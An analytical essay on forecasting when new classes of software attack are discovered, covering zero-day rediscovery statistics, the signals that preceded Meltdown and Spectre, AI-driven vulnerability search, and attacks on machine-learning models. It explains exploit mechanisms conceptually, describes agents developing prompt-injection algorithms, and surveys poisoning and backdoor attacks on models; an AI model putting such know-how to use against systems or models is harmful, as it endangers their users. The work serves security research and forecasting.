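The survival results imply a much higher yearly rate than the 5.7% median. If discovery is equally likely at any time and the average life is 6.9 years, the chance that an exploit becomes public within a year is 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%. A quarter of the exploits became public within 1.51 years, which implies a rate of about 17% a year for young exploits. The 5.7% is lower partly because a median gives little weight to the worst years, and the yearly figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The yearly count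 also seems to include exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those of unknown status, which would lower the share further. For flaws like these, a forecaster should start closer to 13% a year than 6%.

All of this comes from one exploit seller, and nobody else can check the unpublished data. Logan Brown, whose firm Exodus Intelligence also sells zero-days, gave a very different figure in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, putting the average life nearer one year and the maximum at three. The few flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, much closer to Brown's figure.

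### How often two people report the same flaw

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured rediscovery from public records. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, 340 (12.7%) had been reported to the maker by at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for Android, Google's phone operating system.

For the encryption library OpenSSL, the share of flaws found independently by more than one party was only 3.5%, but that is two flaws out of 57, and the records are incomplete. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's own page credits only Mehta, so Heartbleed, the most famous double discovery in the sample, is counted as having a single finder.

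The measured rate of duplicates depends heavily on the rule for counting them. The first version of the paper relied on labels in Chrome's database, but *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that Google's automatic testing system had created many of the duplicates and that some people had reported the same flaw twice. Interim slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave Chrome a rate of 6.2%, with 108 duplicates among 1,739 flaws. In the final paper the rate is 10.8%, with 195 among 1,798, although the software and the size of the sample had hardly changed.

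### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the apparent gap between the studies over a full year disappears if we use RAND's survival figures instead of its 5.7%. The gap over three months is still large, because a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws by then, compared with RAND's figure of 0.87%.

Part of this comes from differences in the flaws themselves. BUSBY kept flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, and its methods may differ from those of people who look for flaws to earn rewards. Figures that the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues suggest that serious flaws are less likely to be found twice: 16.9% of flaws in the most severe tier had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers.

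The two studies also measure time from different starting points. RAND counts from when a private group finds a flaw, perhaps years before anyone else looks at that code. Herr and colleagues count from when somebody reports a flaw, often when many people are examining the same program. More than 60% of the second reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first. Some of those second finders were probably not independent. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that news of one flaw draws many other researchers to the same code, and that even a hint can be enough for an expert to find the flaw.

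The count of rediscoveries in *Taking Stock* also largely stops once a flaw's patch is public, because few people report the flaw after that. This makes the count too low, as do finders who never report anything. Some people inflate the count by reporting one flaw under several names, but Herr and colleagues still expect their figures to be underestimates on the whole.

Both studies predate the use of language models to find flaws, which may be raising the rate of rediscovery. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are now reported more than once.

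Neither study has data on two secret groups finding the same flaw, the case that matters most to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that RAND's figure could be too high for this case, since rival agencies may search in different places. The figure also leaves out theft, which can spread a secret without rediscovery.

A leak of NSA tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers included five serious flaws. Somebody had already found one of them in use, and the maker of the affected product had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into that 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how the five compare with the rest of its stock. The first version of their paper suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to one-third of all zero-days detected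 in use each year, but they withdrew the claim for the same reason.

### From single flaws to whole classes

A class should be easier to rediscover than a single flaw, because finding any instance can reveal the class. Suppose a class has ten instances, and outsiders have a 13% chance of finding each one in a given year. If the ten chances are independent, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.87^10, or 75%. That estimate is probably too high for a new class, because people can find an instance without understanding it, as the long history of null pointer crashes shows.

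Private finders also have more reason to protect a class. Some search many products for one pattern of mistake. Ablon and Bogart note that if somebody else discovers the pattern, patches could eliminate the researcher's whole capability at once. One researcher called such patterns one of their two most important pieces of intellectual property.

Neither study directly gives the chance that an attack class is already in private use when it becomes public. Both measure how often a flaw known to one party is also found by another, but the chance of earlier private use also depends on how many people were searching in secret. The nearest available figure is the 12.7% from *Taking Stock*, which is the share of serious flaws that had a second finder willing to report them. It excludes people who kept their finds to themselves.

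A reasonable starting estimate is a one in four chance that others have also found a new class of attack. The estimate should rise to about one in two if intelligence agencies badly want to break the target, such as a widely used cipher or phone, and the enabling condition has existed for many years. One in ten is more plausible for a feature that has been in wide use for less than a year, since private groups have had little time to search. These numbers are judgements, and the evidence would also fit figures twice or half as high.

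The estimates cover only the use of an attack, and a group can know about an attack without using it to attack anyone. IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis for sixteen years and used it to strengthen a cipher. But a group that wants to attack does not need long, since BUSBY's median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days.

To be scorable, such a forecast should ask whether evidence of earlier private use will appear by a fixed date, and its probability should be well below that of the use itself. Coppersmith confirmed the private discovery twenty years after it was made and four years after the public one. Most holders of a secret attack have less reason to disclose it than a designer who had used it to protect people.

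The table of finders suggests watching more than the academic conferences for public demonstrations. Independent researchers announced several of these classes on mailing lists or in a hacker magazine, and reward programmes now pay people like Birsan to look. Universities and company laboratories deserve closer attention where an experiment needs special equipment or advanced mathematics, as with attacks on processors and ciphers.

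## What signals came before discovery

A forecaster who watches conferences and mailing lists learns of a new attack class when somebody demonstrates it, so predicting one requires earlier evidence. Such evidence exists for Meltdown and Spectre, the attacks on speculative execution that researchers published in January 2018. Some of the people involved wrote down their suspicions before anyone had publicly shown that the attacks worked.

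### How the two attacks work

A processor can lose a lot of time waiting for memory. *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017) gives the time for a read from main memory as around 200 clock cycles, compared with about 5 for the nearest cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. When a program's next step depends on a value that has not arrived yet, the processor guesses and carries on, which is called speculative execution. It keeps the work if the guess was right, and otherwise discards the results and goes back to where it guessed. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that people had assumed wrong guesses did not matter for security because the processor undoes them.

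When a processor discards work, the data it fetched for that work stays in the cache, and a program can find out what is there by timing its own reads. An attacker therefore tries to make the processor fetch, during work it will discard, memory whose location depends on a secret. The timing then shows which location the processor fetched, and the attacker can work out the secret from that.

In Spectre, the victim's program reads the data the attacker wants. Suppose the program checks that a requested item lies inside a list before reading it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will pass, so when the attacker requests something far outside the list, the processor starts the read before the check has finished. In Meltdown, the attacker's program reads memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A vulnerable processor marks the read as forbidden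 but doesn't act on the mark until the instruction completes, so later instructions can use the forbidden value in the meantime.

Under the counting rule, Meltdown and Spectre belong to one class. A processor whose discarded work left no trace would stop both, although checking permissions earlier would stop only Meltdown.

### The warning of 1995

Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995), in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, searched a family of Intel chips for features that could undermine a secure system. They argued that people examined hardware protection far less closely than software, and that growing complexity made this hard to justify. They warned that programs could pass information through the timing of the cache. They also listed as a security flaw that, in one operating mode, the processor may fetch instructions that should be out of reach. After Meltdown, Dave B (2018), in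 *Speculation & meldown. Nothing new!*, posted that item to a FreeBSD mailing list.

Two ingredients of Meltdown were therefore in print in May 1995, but nobody had combined them. The Pentium Pro, Intel's first chip of this family with speculative execution, came out only that year, according to Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018). The 1995 paper warned about hardware in general and two weak points in particular. It did not say that this attack was possible, so it does not count as the first written warning (W).

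*On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) explains why the designers did not make the connection themselves. Since the IBM System/360 of 1964, the industry had defined a correct processor as one that produces the right results, however long it takes, so a leak through timing did not count as an error. Side channels had been known since at least the 1970s, when attackers could guess a password on the TENEX system one letter at a time by watching how far the comparison got. But many processor designers saw such leaks as a modest concern at most, and they treated speculation as invisible to programs.

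The leak was also harder to measure in 1995. Hackaday points out that later chips had faster caches, which widened the time gap between cached and uncached reads until it stood out clearly from the noise.

### Closing in, 2005 to 2017

Research on cache timing began to grow quickly around 2005, when Colin Percival used it to recover an encryption key from another program on the same processor. According to Fogh's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Hund, Willems and Holz noticed in 2013 that when a program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before it refuses. They could use this to learn the kernel's layout, which operating systems randomize to hinder attackers, but not its contents.

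In 2016, *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* (Fogh and Gruss, 2016) reported a leak of the same kind through an instruction that loads data in advance. Another group found that year that branch prediction, the mechanism behind many of the processor's guesses, also leaked information. That December, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016), in *Do Hardware Cache Flushing Operations Actually Meet Our Expectations?*, tried to clear the traces that one program leaves for the next. They found no documented way to clear the branch predictor on Intel's chips and concluded that programs could not share a processor core securely, whatever the loss in performance. Yarom later helped find Spectre.

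The 2016 findings were real, but one of the explanations was wrong. Later research showed that speculative execution inside the kernel, not the advance-loading instruction, caused the leak Fogh and Gruss had seen. They had therefore been measuring the effect behind the later attacks without recognising it.

Fogh, who worked at the security company G Data and did most of this research in his spare time, made the connection to speculation around the start of 2017. His idea for reading kernel memory needed four things to be true of Intel's design:

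- The processor carries on after it has marked a read as forbidden.
- The next instructions run before it acts on the mark.
- Those instructions can load data into the cache.
- The forbidden value reaches them.

He tested a laptop chip that July. Reading back a marked piece of his own memory took 71 cycles on average, compared with 286 when he left out the instruction that should have loaded it. The first three conditions therefore held. The fourth seemed to fail, because the processor appeared to pass on a zero instead of the kernel's value.

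Fogh published a negative result on speculative execution on 28 July 2017, but said he felt he had opened a Pandora's box, because speculation continued past a security boundary and left traces. This is the best date for the first written warning about speculative execution, just over five months before public disclosure. Horn, of Google's Project Zero, had already reported the attack to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017 (Horn 2018).

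### Why several teams arrived together

Intel received four reports of the bug within months. Paul Kocher, who sent one of them, called it "a crazy coincidence" in a *Wired* article that Gruber (2018) quotes. Fogh disagrees, comparing processor research to mapping unknown country, where researchers all start from the same published map and so see much the same edge. He writes that by the end of 2016 the bug "was surrounded on all sides".

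The sequence of events mostly supports Fogh, but it also reduces the number of independent discoveries. Horn found the attacks in April 2017 and had drawn on some of the same earlier papers, according to the Taipei Times. Kocher's group learned of the overlap with Google only after reporting its own results. But Thomas Prescher of Cyberus, a German company, started from Fogh's blog post, discussed it with friends and had partly confirmed the attack by two the next morning. The team at Graz University of Technology had been hearing the idea from Fogh since 2016. That leaves Horn, Kocher's group and Fogh, who did not learn of the attack from one another, although Fogh had not produced a full attack.

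The Graz team had doubted Fogh because they thought Intel would have caught such a large flaw in testing. They changed their minds because of how other companies behaved. In May 2017, *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64* (Gruss, 2017) had proposed a Linux patch called KAISER, which was meant to protect the kernel's layout by hiding the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. By autumn, engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were pushing hard to get it into Linux, sometimes without saying why. Amazon wanted the patch even though it had measured a slowdown of about 400 percent on some operations. The Graz researchers guessed that a worse attack existed, tested for it on 3 December and found Meltdown.

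Fogh chose the papers in his account after he knew where they led, which weakens it as evidence. He partly admits this, saying that other people would choose different papers. He also thinks that most researchers did not believe the bug existed. The months he and others spent acting on the signal are better evidence that people could recognize it at the time. But people who followed an equally promising set of papers and found nothing probably left no record.

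### Malfunctions that looked harmless

Other classes of attack first appeared as faults. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues published a study in which they fed random characters to Unix programs. Many programs crashed, mostly for familiar reasons such as unchecked pointers and arrays. But the C shell, a program for typing commands, crashed because it had put the user's text into an error message and then used that message as a template for printing. Format string attacks exploit this mistake, but Miller and his colleagues treated it as a matter of reliability. Nine years later, on 20 September 1999, Tymm Twillman posted an attack that exploited the same mistake in ProFTPD, a file server.

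Some specialists thought a null pointer could do no worse than crash a program, because operating systems usually leave the memory at address zero empty and a program that follows a null pointer there stops. As van der Veen and colleagues recount, Barnaby Jack, and separately Matt Miller and Ken Johnson, explored ways around this on particular systems. After Mark Dowd's attack in 2008, so many null pointer attacks on operating system kernels followed that people in the field named 2009 after them. Van der Veen and colleagues still describe most null pointer errors as extremely hard, if not impossible, to exploit, so the old assumption holds for most of them, though not all.

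Rowhammer began as a manufacturing problem. Manufacturers had known for decades that activity in one row of memory can disturb the charges that store bits in the next, and they tried to prevent the resulting errors through design and factory tests. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that an ordinary program could cause these errors in most of the memory modules they tested, and suggested that an attacker might be able to use them to take over a machine. Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien did so in March 2015. The 2014 paper was therefore a written warning published less than a year before the first demonstrated attack.

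Engineers had asked how often format string bugs and Rowhammer bit flips would occur in normal use. That is the right question for reliability, but an attacker can trigger a rare fault on purpose, as many times as necessary.

### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Cases | Time before demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Written design warning | Buffer overflow, 1972 | 16 years |
| | Processor pitfalls, 1995 (ingredients only) | 23 years |
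| | Code reuse, 1997 | 2 months |
| | Rowhammer, 2014 | under 1 year |
| Crash or reliability fault | Format strings, 1990 | 9 years |
| | Null pointers, 2001 | 7 years |
| | Memory disturbance errors | decades |
| Partial results converging | Speculative execution, 2013–2016 | 1 to 5 years |
| Fall in the cost of experiment | SQL injection, late 1990s | almost none |

A design warning is little help in predicting when an attack will be discovered, since the time between warning and discovery ranges from two months to more than twenty years. Converging results are a better guide to timing because each one removes a step that an attacker would otherwise have to work out, but only one case supports this.

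The evidence for the fourth signal is the weakest. SQL injection fits, since testing for it took only a browser. Testing for speculative execution flaws gradually took less effort, as the timing gap widened and researchers published better ways to measure it. By 2017 it took very little. Fogh worked in hotel rooms and on free evenings, and Prescher needed one night.

The push to adopt KAISER does not belong in the table. When a defence slows systems down and nobody will explain why it is needed, that is a sign that somebody has already found an attack. It can therefore help forecast when an attack will be published, but not when one will be discovered.

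### Hits and false alarms

All of these signals come from attacks that succeeded, which makes them look more predictive than they are. To test a signal, a forecaster needs to know what share of the features that someone later attacked in a new way had shown it (the hit rate), and what share of the features that nobody attacked had shown it (the false-alarm rate).

The seven separate classes in the dated table of past attacks give a rough estimate of the hit rate. Three of them (format strings, null pointers and Rowhammer) appeared as malfunctions at least a year before the first demonstration, a hit rate of 3/7, or 43%. For written warnings at least a year ahead, the rate is 1/7, or 2/7 if the 1995 paper counts. The rate for malfunctions is probably too high, because historians looked for early signs once they knew the outcome. The rate for warnings may be too low, because some warnings have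 been lost.

False alarms are harder to count because few people write histories of them. The best substitute is a list of leads that somebody wrote before knowing which would work. In November 2018, researchers checked eight other kinds of error that a processor might handle too late, as it does in Meltdown. Two of the eight leaked data, and the rest, including division by zero and invalid instructions, did not. That is a success rate of a quarter, but the researchers were looking for new variants of a recently discovered major flaw, which is easier than finding a new class.

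In 2021 another group listed seven kinds of processor optimisation, many of them still only proposals, that could leak secrets in new ways. At least one, a mechanism that treats stored data as addresses to fetch from, was found in Apple's chips in 2022, and researchers used it to extract encryption keys in 2024.

Other warnings have been correct, but the attacks they described stayed impractical for a long time because the conditions they needed were rare or did not exist. By the mid-1980s, the US Defense Department was worried about covert channels, through which two programs secretly pass information. For years these mattered mainly to military systems. Ge and colleagues explain that cloud computing and app stores later made them a commercial problem by putting strangers' programs on the same hardware. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could break the most common public-key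 ciphers, but thirty years later nobody had publicly shown a machine large enough to do it.

None of these lists gives a false-alarm rate, because they contain only features that had already drawn suspicion. Estimating that rate requires a sample chosen without regard to what happened later, such as every feature in the contents pages of a processor manual from 2005. One person, who doesn't know the outcomes, would use only documents from that year to mark which features showed the signal. Another would record which features someone attacked in a new way within a fixed period, such as ten years. The period must be fixed because of right truncation, which means that a feature that looks like a false alarm today may still be attacked later.

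### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a widely used feature has a 5% chance of giving rise to a new attack class within ten years. Then a bug report appears in which a stranger's input makes the feature malfunction, and the developers call it harmless. Take the hit rate of 43% from the record and assume a false-alarm rate of 10%. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(attack | signal) = (0.05 × 0.43) / (0.05 × 0.43 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.18

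For example, among 1,000 such features, someone will attack 50, and about 21 of those show the signal. Of the 950 that nobody will attack, 95 also show it. Someone will therefore attack about 21 of the 116 features that show the signal, or 18%. That is more than three times the 5% rate for all 1,000 features, but nobody will attack about four out of five of the features that show the signal.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured. If that rate is 30%, the result falls to 7%, and if it is 2%, the result rises to 53%. The hit rate matters less, since even a perfect one would raise the result only to 34%.

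A second signal would raise the probability again only if it is separate evidence. Suppose three papers report partial results, and each is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming than if one isn't. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 27. If the second and third papers grew out of the first, as much of the work on Fogh's list did, the right multiplier could be close to 3.

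### A checklist for a technology in use today

1. Name the design feature that an attack would exploit, and check whether it is in wide use. If it isn't, a correct warning may stay impractical for decades.
2. Look for design warnings in evaluation reports, standards and manuals. Note whether each one describes a whole attack, or only ingredients, or a weakness that people have already exploited, like the mixing of instructions and data in language models.
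3. Ask what the designers' definition of "correct" leaves out. For processors it was timing.
4. Search bug reports for faults that a stranger's input can trigger. Where developers call one harmless, find out whether anybody has tried to control it or whether they have only seen it crash.
5. List the partial results and the steps still missing. Count groups that started from different work, since five papers from one circle may amount to one signal.
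6. Read the negative results closely. Fogh's failed on one condition out of four, which is very different from failing on all of them.
7. Estimate what an experiment costs in equipment, time and knowledge, and compare that with two years ago.
8. Watch for expensive defences that companies adopt without a convincing reason. If you find one, raise the chance that an attack already exists.
9. Write down the starting probability, both error rates and an end date before looking up what other people predict. Keep the forecasts that come to nothing, because they are the only way to measure the false-alarm rate.

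## How AI search changes the time to discovery

The time it took to discover past classes of attack is a guide to the future only if the rate of searching stays about the same, and AI has changed that rate. A company can now use thousands of copies of a model to read a program's code, guess where it might fail and test each guess, so one year may include more searching than the previous ten.

### Flaws before AI search

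Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated the average lifetime of a flaw, about four years, by working backwards from fixes. Version-control software records when each line of a program last changed. For each of more than 5,000 flaws, they found the change that fixed it and averaged the dates when the surrounding lines had last changed, to estimate when the flaw was introduced. On 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, the method overestimated the lifetime by 117 days on average. Individual estimates could be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out over twenty or more flaws.

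The lifetimes fit an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,501 days, so a flaw that has survived for ten years is as likely to be found in the next year as one that is a month old. That chance is 1 − e^(−365/1501), or about 22%. The real chance is lower, because the data contain only flaws that somebody eventually fixed.

Fuzzing, an earlier kind of automated search, had surprisingly little effect on these lifetimes. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes, and open-source projects began to use modern ones widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected lifetimes to rise while fuzzers turned up old flaws and then to fall, but they saw neither change in the Linux kernel. One reason may be that each improvement to the tools reached flaws the last version had missed, as happened with Linux's USB drivers in 2017 and again in 2019. Another possible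 reason is that the data left out the many fuzzer-found bugs that never get a number in the public catalogue.

How soon attackers find a program's first security flaw may depend less on code quality than on how well they know the program. Clark, Frei and colleagues, in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs. Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there. But in 62% of releases, the wait for the first security flaw was longer than the wait from the first to the second. A steady rate of discovery would give about 50%, so the effect is real but moderate. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days.

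The better evidence is that 77% of these first flaws also affected earlier versions. They had gone unnoticed through at least one previous release, so they were not easy mistakes introduced by the new one. The first flaw also tended to be found relatively sooner when it was in old code, which attackers had more time to study. But Clark and colleagues did not measure familiarity directly, and they acknowledge that one published flaw may simply draw other attackers to the same program.

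If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, AI removes much of it. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites.

### What AI search has found

In January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve flaws, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE's account, which dates three of the flaws to between 1998 and 2000. If flaw lifetimes followed an exponential distribution with the earlier OpenSSL average of seven years, about 3% of flaws would last at least 25 years, but three of these twelve did. Twelve is a small sample, and the exponential fits very old flaws poorly. Still, people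 and fuzzers had examined this library for two decades, so the AI probably found flaws that they were unlikely to find.

Finds like these will raise the measured average lifetime for a while, so a forecaster who looked only at that average could conclude that discovery had slowed when it had sped up.

Anthropic, an American AI company, announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple set-up in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Each copy ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and another copy checked the resulting reports.

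About a thousand AI search runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets anyone who can reach the machine over a network crash it. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw, another thousand runs would have a 37% chance of missing it.

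Costs had fallen further by November. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*, reports that a researcher at the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java in one hour. Writing an exploit took two more hours, and the total cost was less than $200. The private group in RAND's study had taken a median of 22 days to get from a flaw to an exploit. However, published costs come from successful searches, and few people report what they spent on failed ones.

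The best-known figure for Mythos Preview measures exploitation rather than discovery. Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit flaws that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser. The earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These were repeated attempts on a limited set of flaws, in a test version of Firefox without the sandbox that normally confines a break-in. According to the blog flyingpenguin, Anthropic's Firefox result drops to 4.4% without the two most productive flaws.

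Other organisations have had similar success finding flaws. FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, published eight security advisories in April 2026. Fort attributes three to Anthropic and three to AISLE in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports finding 14,090 new vulnerabilities in 3,915 projects. It compares this with OSS-Fuzz, a large fuzzing service that helped find and fix more than 10,000 in seven years. The comparison favours the AI because the OSS-Fuzz figure includes only vulnerabilities that were fixed.

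The flaws are often serious too. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a Google analysis that found AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. This difference may partly reflect what people ask the models to look for.

### New flaws in old classes

None of these discoveries is a new class of attack. The OpenBSD flaw causes the system to follow a null pointer, and the worst of the OpenSSL flaws was a buffer overflow. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Mythos Preview used well-understood exploit techniques and add that most human attackers do the same.

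A year without a new class is weak evidence that AI can't find one. The seven separate classes in the dated table of past attacks first appeared between 1988 and 2018, or about one every four years. At that rate, about 80% of years would pass without a new class. If AI had made discovery five times faster, 32% of years would still pass without one. The table leaves out many lesser-known classes, so the true rate is higher and a year without a new class is slightly stronger evidence than calculated here.

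Critics doubt that some of the finds were discoveries at all. Anthropic's announcement featured a flaw in FreeBSD's network file system that lets a stranger take control of the machine. In an analysis that Giacomo quotes on a mailing list, Rival Security found that a flaw published in 2007 involved nearly the same mistake and nearly the same repair. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* traces both flaws to code written by 2000. MIT repaired its copy in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the code a year later without the repair. flyingpenguin argues that the model merely retrieved the 2007 repair from its training data.

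This objection is a good reason not to call the find original, but it has little bearing on the time to discovery, because human experts had been able to read the same repair for more than eighteen years and FreeBSD remained vulnerable. It does help predict which flaws AI will find first, since those that resemble a published flaw should be among the easiest to find.

Other discoveries combine old techniques. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* describes an attack on most major web servers that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, put together from two techniques that had been public for a decade. One makes a server set aside a lot of memory in response to a small message, and the other keeps the server from releasing it. Its author had reviewed the design of the affected feature in 2012 and had not thought of the attack.

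The combination fails the test for a new class because complete fixes for the two older techniques would stop it. But combining known ingredients can lead to a new class, as it did with Meltdown. An AI that is good at combining techniques could make a discovery like that, though the HTTP/2 attack doesn't show that it can.

Agents have also devised new algorithms for attacking AI models. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave them more than thirty published methods, a program to score new ones and a fixed computing budget. The best new algorithm, which the agents had developed on other models, succeeded in every prompt injection test against a large model trained to resist such attacks, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. All these algorithms require access to a model's internal workings, so they can't be used directly against a product that outsiders can only send text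 to.

The agents found better attacks within a known class, mostly by recombining old methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and agents that started with only one method did much worse. The researchers suspect that their set-up is partly to blame, because the agents had to complete a whole attack before they could learn from it. The two best-performing agents, which ran on models from different companies, independently reached the same idea. If that is typical, a thousand AI searches will explore a narrower range of ideas than a thousand people would, and independent rediscovery will become more common.

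Outside security, AI has solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, including two that *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a weaker result in AI research. Two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and they achieved only 15% and 2% of the human method's gain.

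### Which delays AI can shorten

AI shortens delays most where experiments were slow and laborious, since a model can run thousands of tests on an ordinary program overnight. It should also help find flaws that are hard to see in the code, such as format string bugs, because a model that tries unusual inputs can trigger them even when the code looks harmless.

AI may also reduce delays caused by false confidence, as with null pointers. The OpenBSD flaw depends on two mistakes, the first of which is normally harmless on its own. A busy engineer might have stopped after finding the first, but the model went on to find a case in which the two together crash the system. However, models are trained on what specialists write, so they may reproduce some of the same false confidence.

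When attackers delay using a new class of attack because they have an easier method, as with code reuse, AI could shorten or lengthen the delay. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled people had limited attackers to valuable targets or generic attacks. Agents make it practical to tailor attacks to thousands of smaller targets, so more kinds of attack become worth trying. But AI also gives attackers many new instances of old classes, and they have less need for a new class while those instances last. The pressure to find a new class should grow as defenders repair the old flaws.

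### Where more searching doesn't help

A search needs a way to recognise success. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool can confirm them automatically, and all 112 Firefox bugs that the earlier model reported were real. No such tool exists for a class of attack that nobody has thought of. Before Meltdown, for example, a processor that leaked secrets through timing would have passed its tests. Where only an expert can tell a real find from a false one, the search can go only as fast as the expert can check its results. Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic had not published the model's rate of false alarms before filtering.

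Schneier and Lie also expect models to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source programs, and less well on industrial control systems, medical devices and older embedded software. This is the familiarity effect again, applied to the model instead of the attacker. An attacker who knows one of these less familiar systems well could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

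Some attacks also depend on equipment, or on a feature that few people use yet. Shor's attack on public-key ciphers, for example, requires a large quantum computer, and more searching won't make one available sooner.

Repair is limited by the time software maintainers have. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes maintainers who must sort through more reports in the same limited time. Attackers are less constrained. Calif gave a model the public repairs for two web servers and learned that three others were vulnerable. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a major flaw in the web programming language PHP in October, and that attempted attacks surged as details leaked. Faster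 search can therefore shorten the exploitation lag without shortening the defence lag.

### Years or search effort

To predict new instances of a known class of flaw in public source code, a forecaster should rely almost entirely on search effort rather than calendar years, and count how many capable searches have already failed to find one. The OpenBSD flaw went unreported for 27 years, but that was a poor guide to how hard it would be to find once a thousand runs cost $20,000.

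Until AI search finds a new class of attack, forecasts of new classes should still rely mostly on how many years past discoveries took. A reasonable starting rule is to count each year of heavy AI search as two ordinary years if a model can read the feature's design, run experiments on it and check the results automatically, and as one otherwise. The factor of two is a judgement, and the evidence so far would also fit a factor of one or five.

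## The record of attacks on AI models and agents

Researchers have published attacks on machine-learning systems since at least 2004, and the early targets were spam filters. The five dates used for ordinary software also apply to these attacks, although the start dates are even harder to determine.

### Attacks on learned models

A simple learned spam filter gives each word a weight based on past mail and blocks a message whose total weight is too high. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces evasion to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few careful changes could get a message past such a filter without making the message unreadable. Spammers also misspelled telltale words and added words typical of ordinary mail. In 2005 they began putting the message in an attached image, where a filter that read only text would miss it.

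In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep network, a model with many layers of learned calculations, misidentify an object in a picture. Many later papers treated that result as the start of the field. Biggio and Roli object that Szegedy and colleagues had rediscovered something researchers had already studied for years. Biggio and Roli are right under the counting rule, because a model that resisted altered inputs would stop both the 2013 attack and the earlier one.

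Poisoning targets the data a model learns from. If a mail filter keeps learning from incoming mail, anyone who sends mail contributes to its training data. Barreno and colleagues described the danger in a 2006 taxonomy, and researchers demonstrated attacks that same year on programs that learned to recognise network worms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) counts Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of poisoning. Tay was meant to learn language from its users, and in 2016 it learned offensive statements from them.

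A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a road-sign classifier that misclassified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. The classifier performed normally on other pictures, so a customer who had paid someone else to train it would have seen nothing wrong.

Three other attacks take information out of a model:

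- In membership inference, the attacker learns whether a particular record was in the training data, often because the model is more confident about examples it has seen before.
- In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers.
- In training-data extraction, the attacker prompts a language model until it reproduces text it has memorised, such as somebody's phone number.

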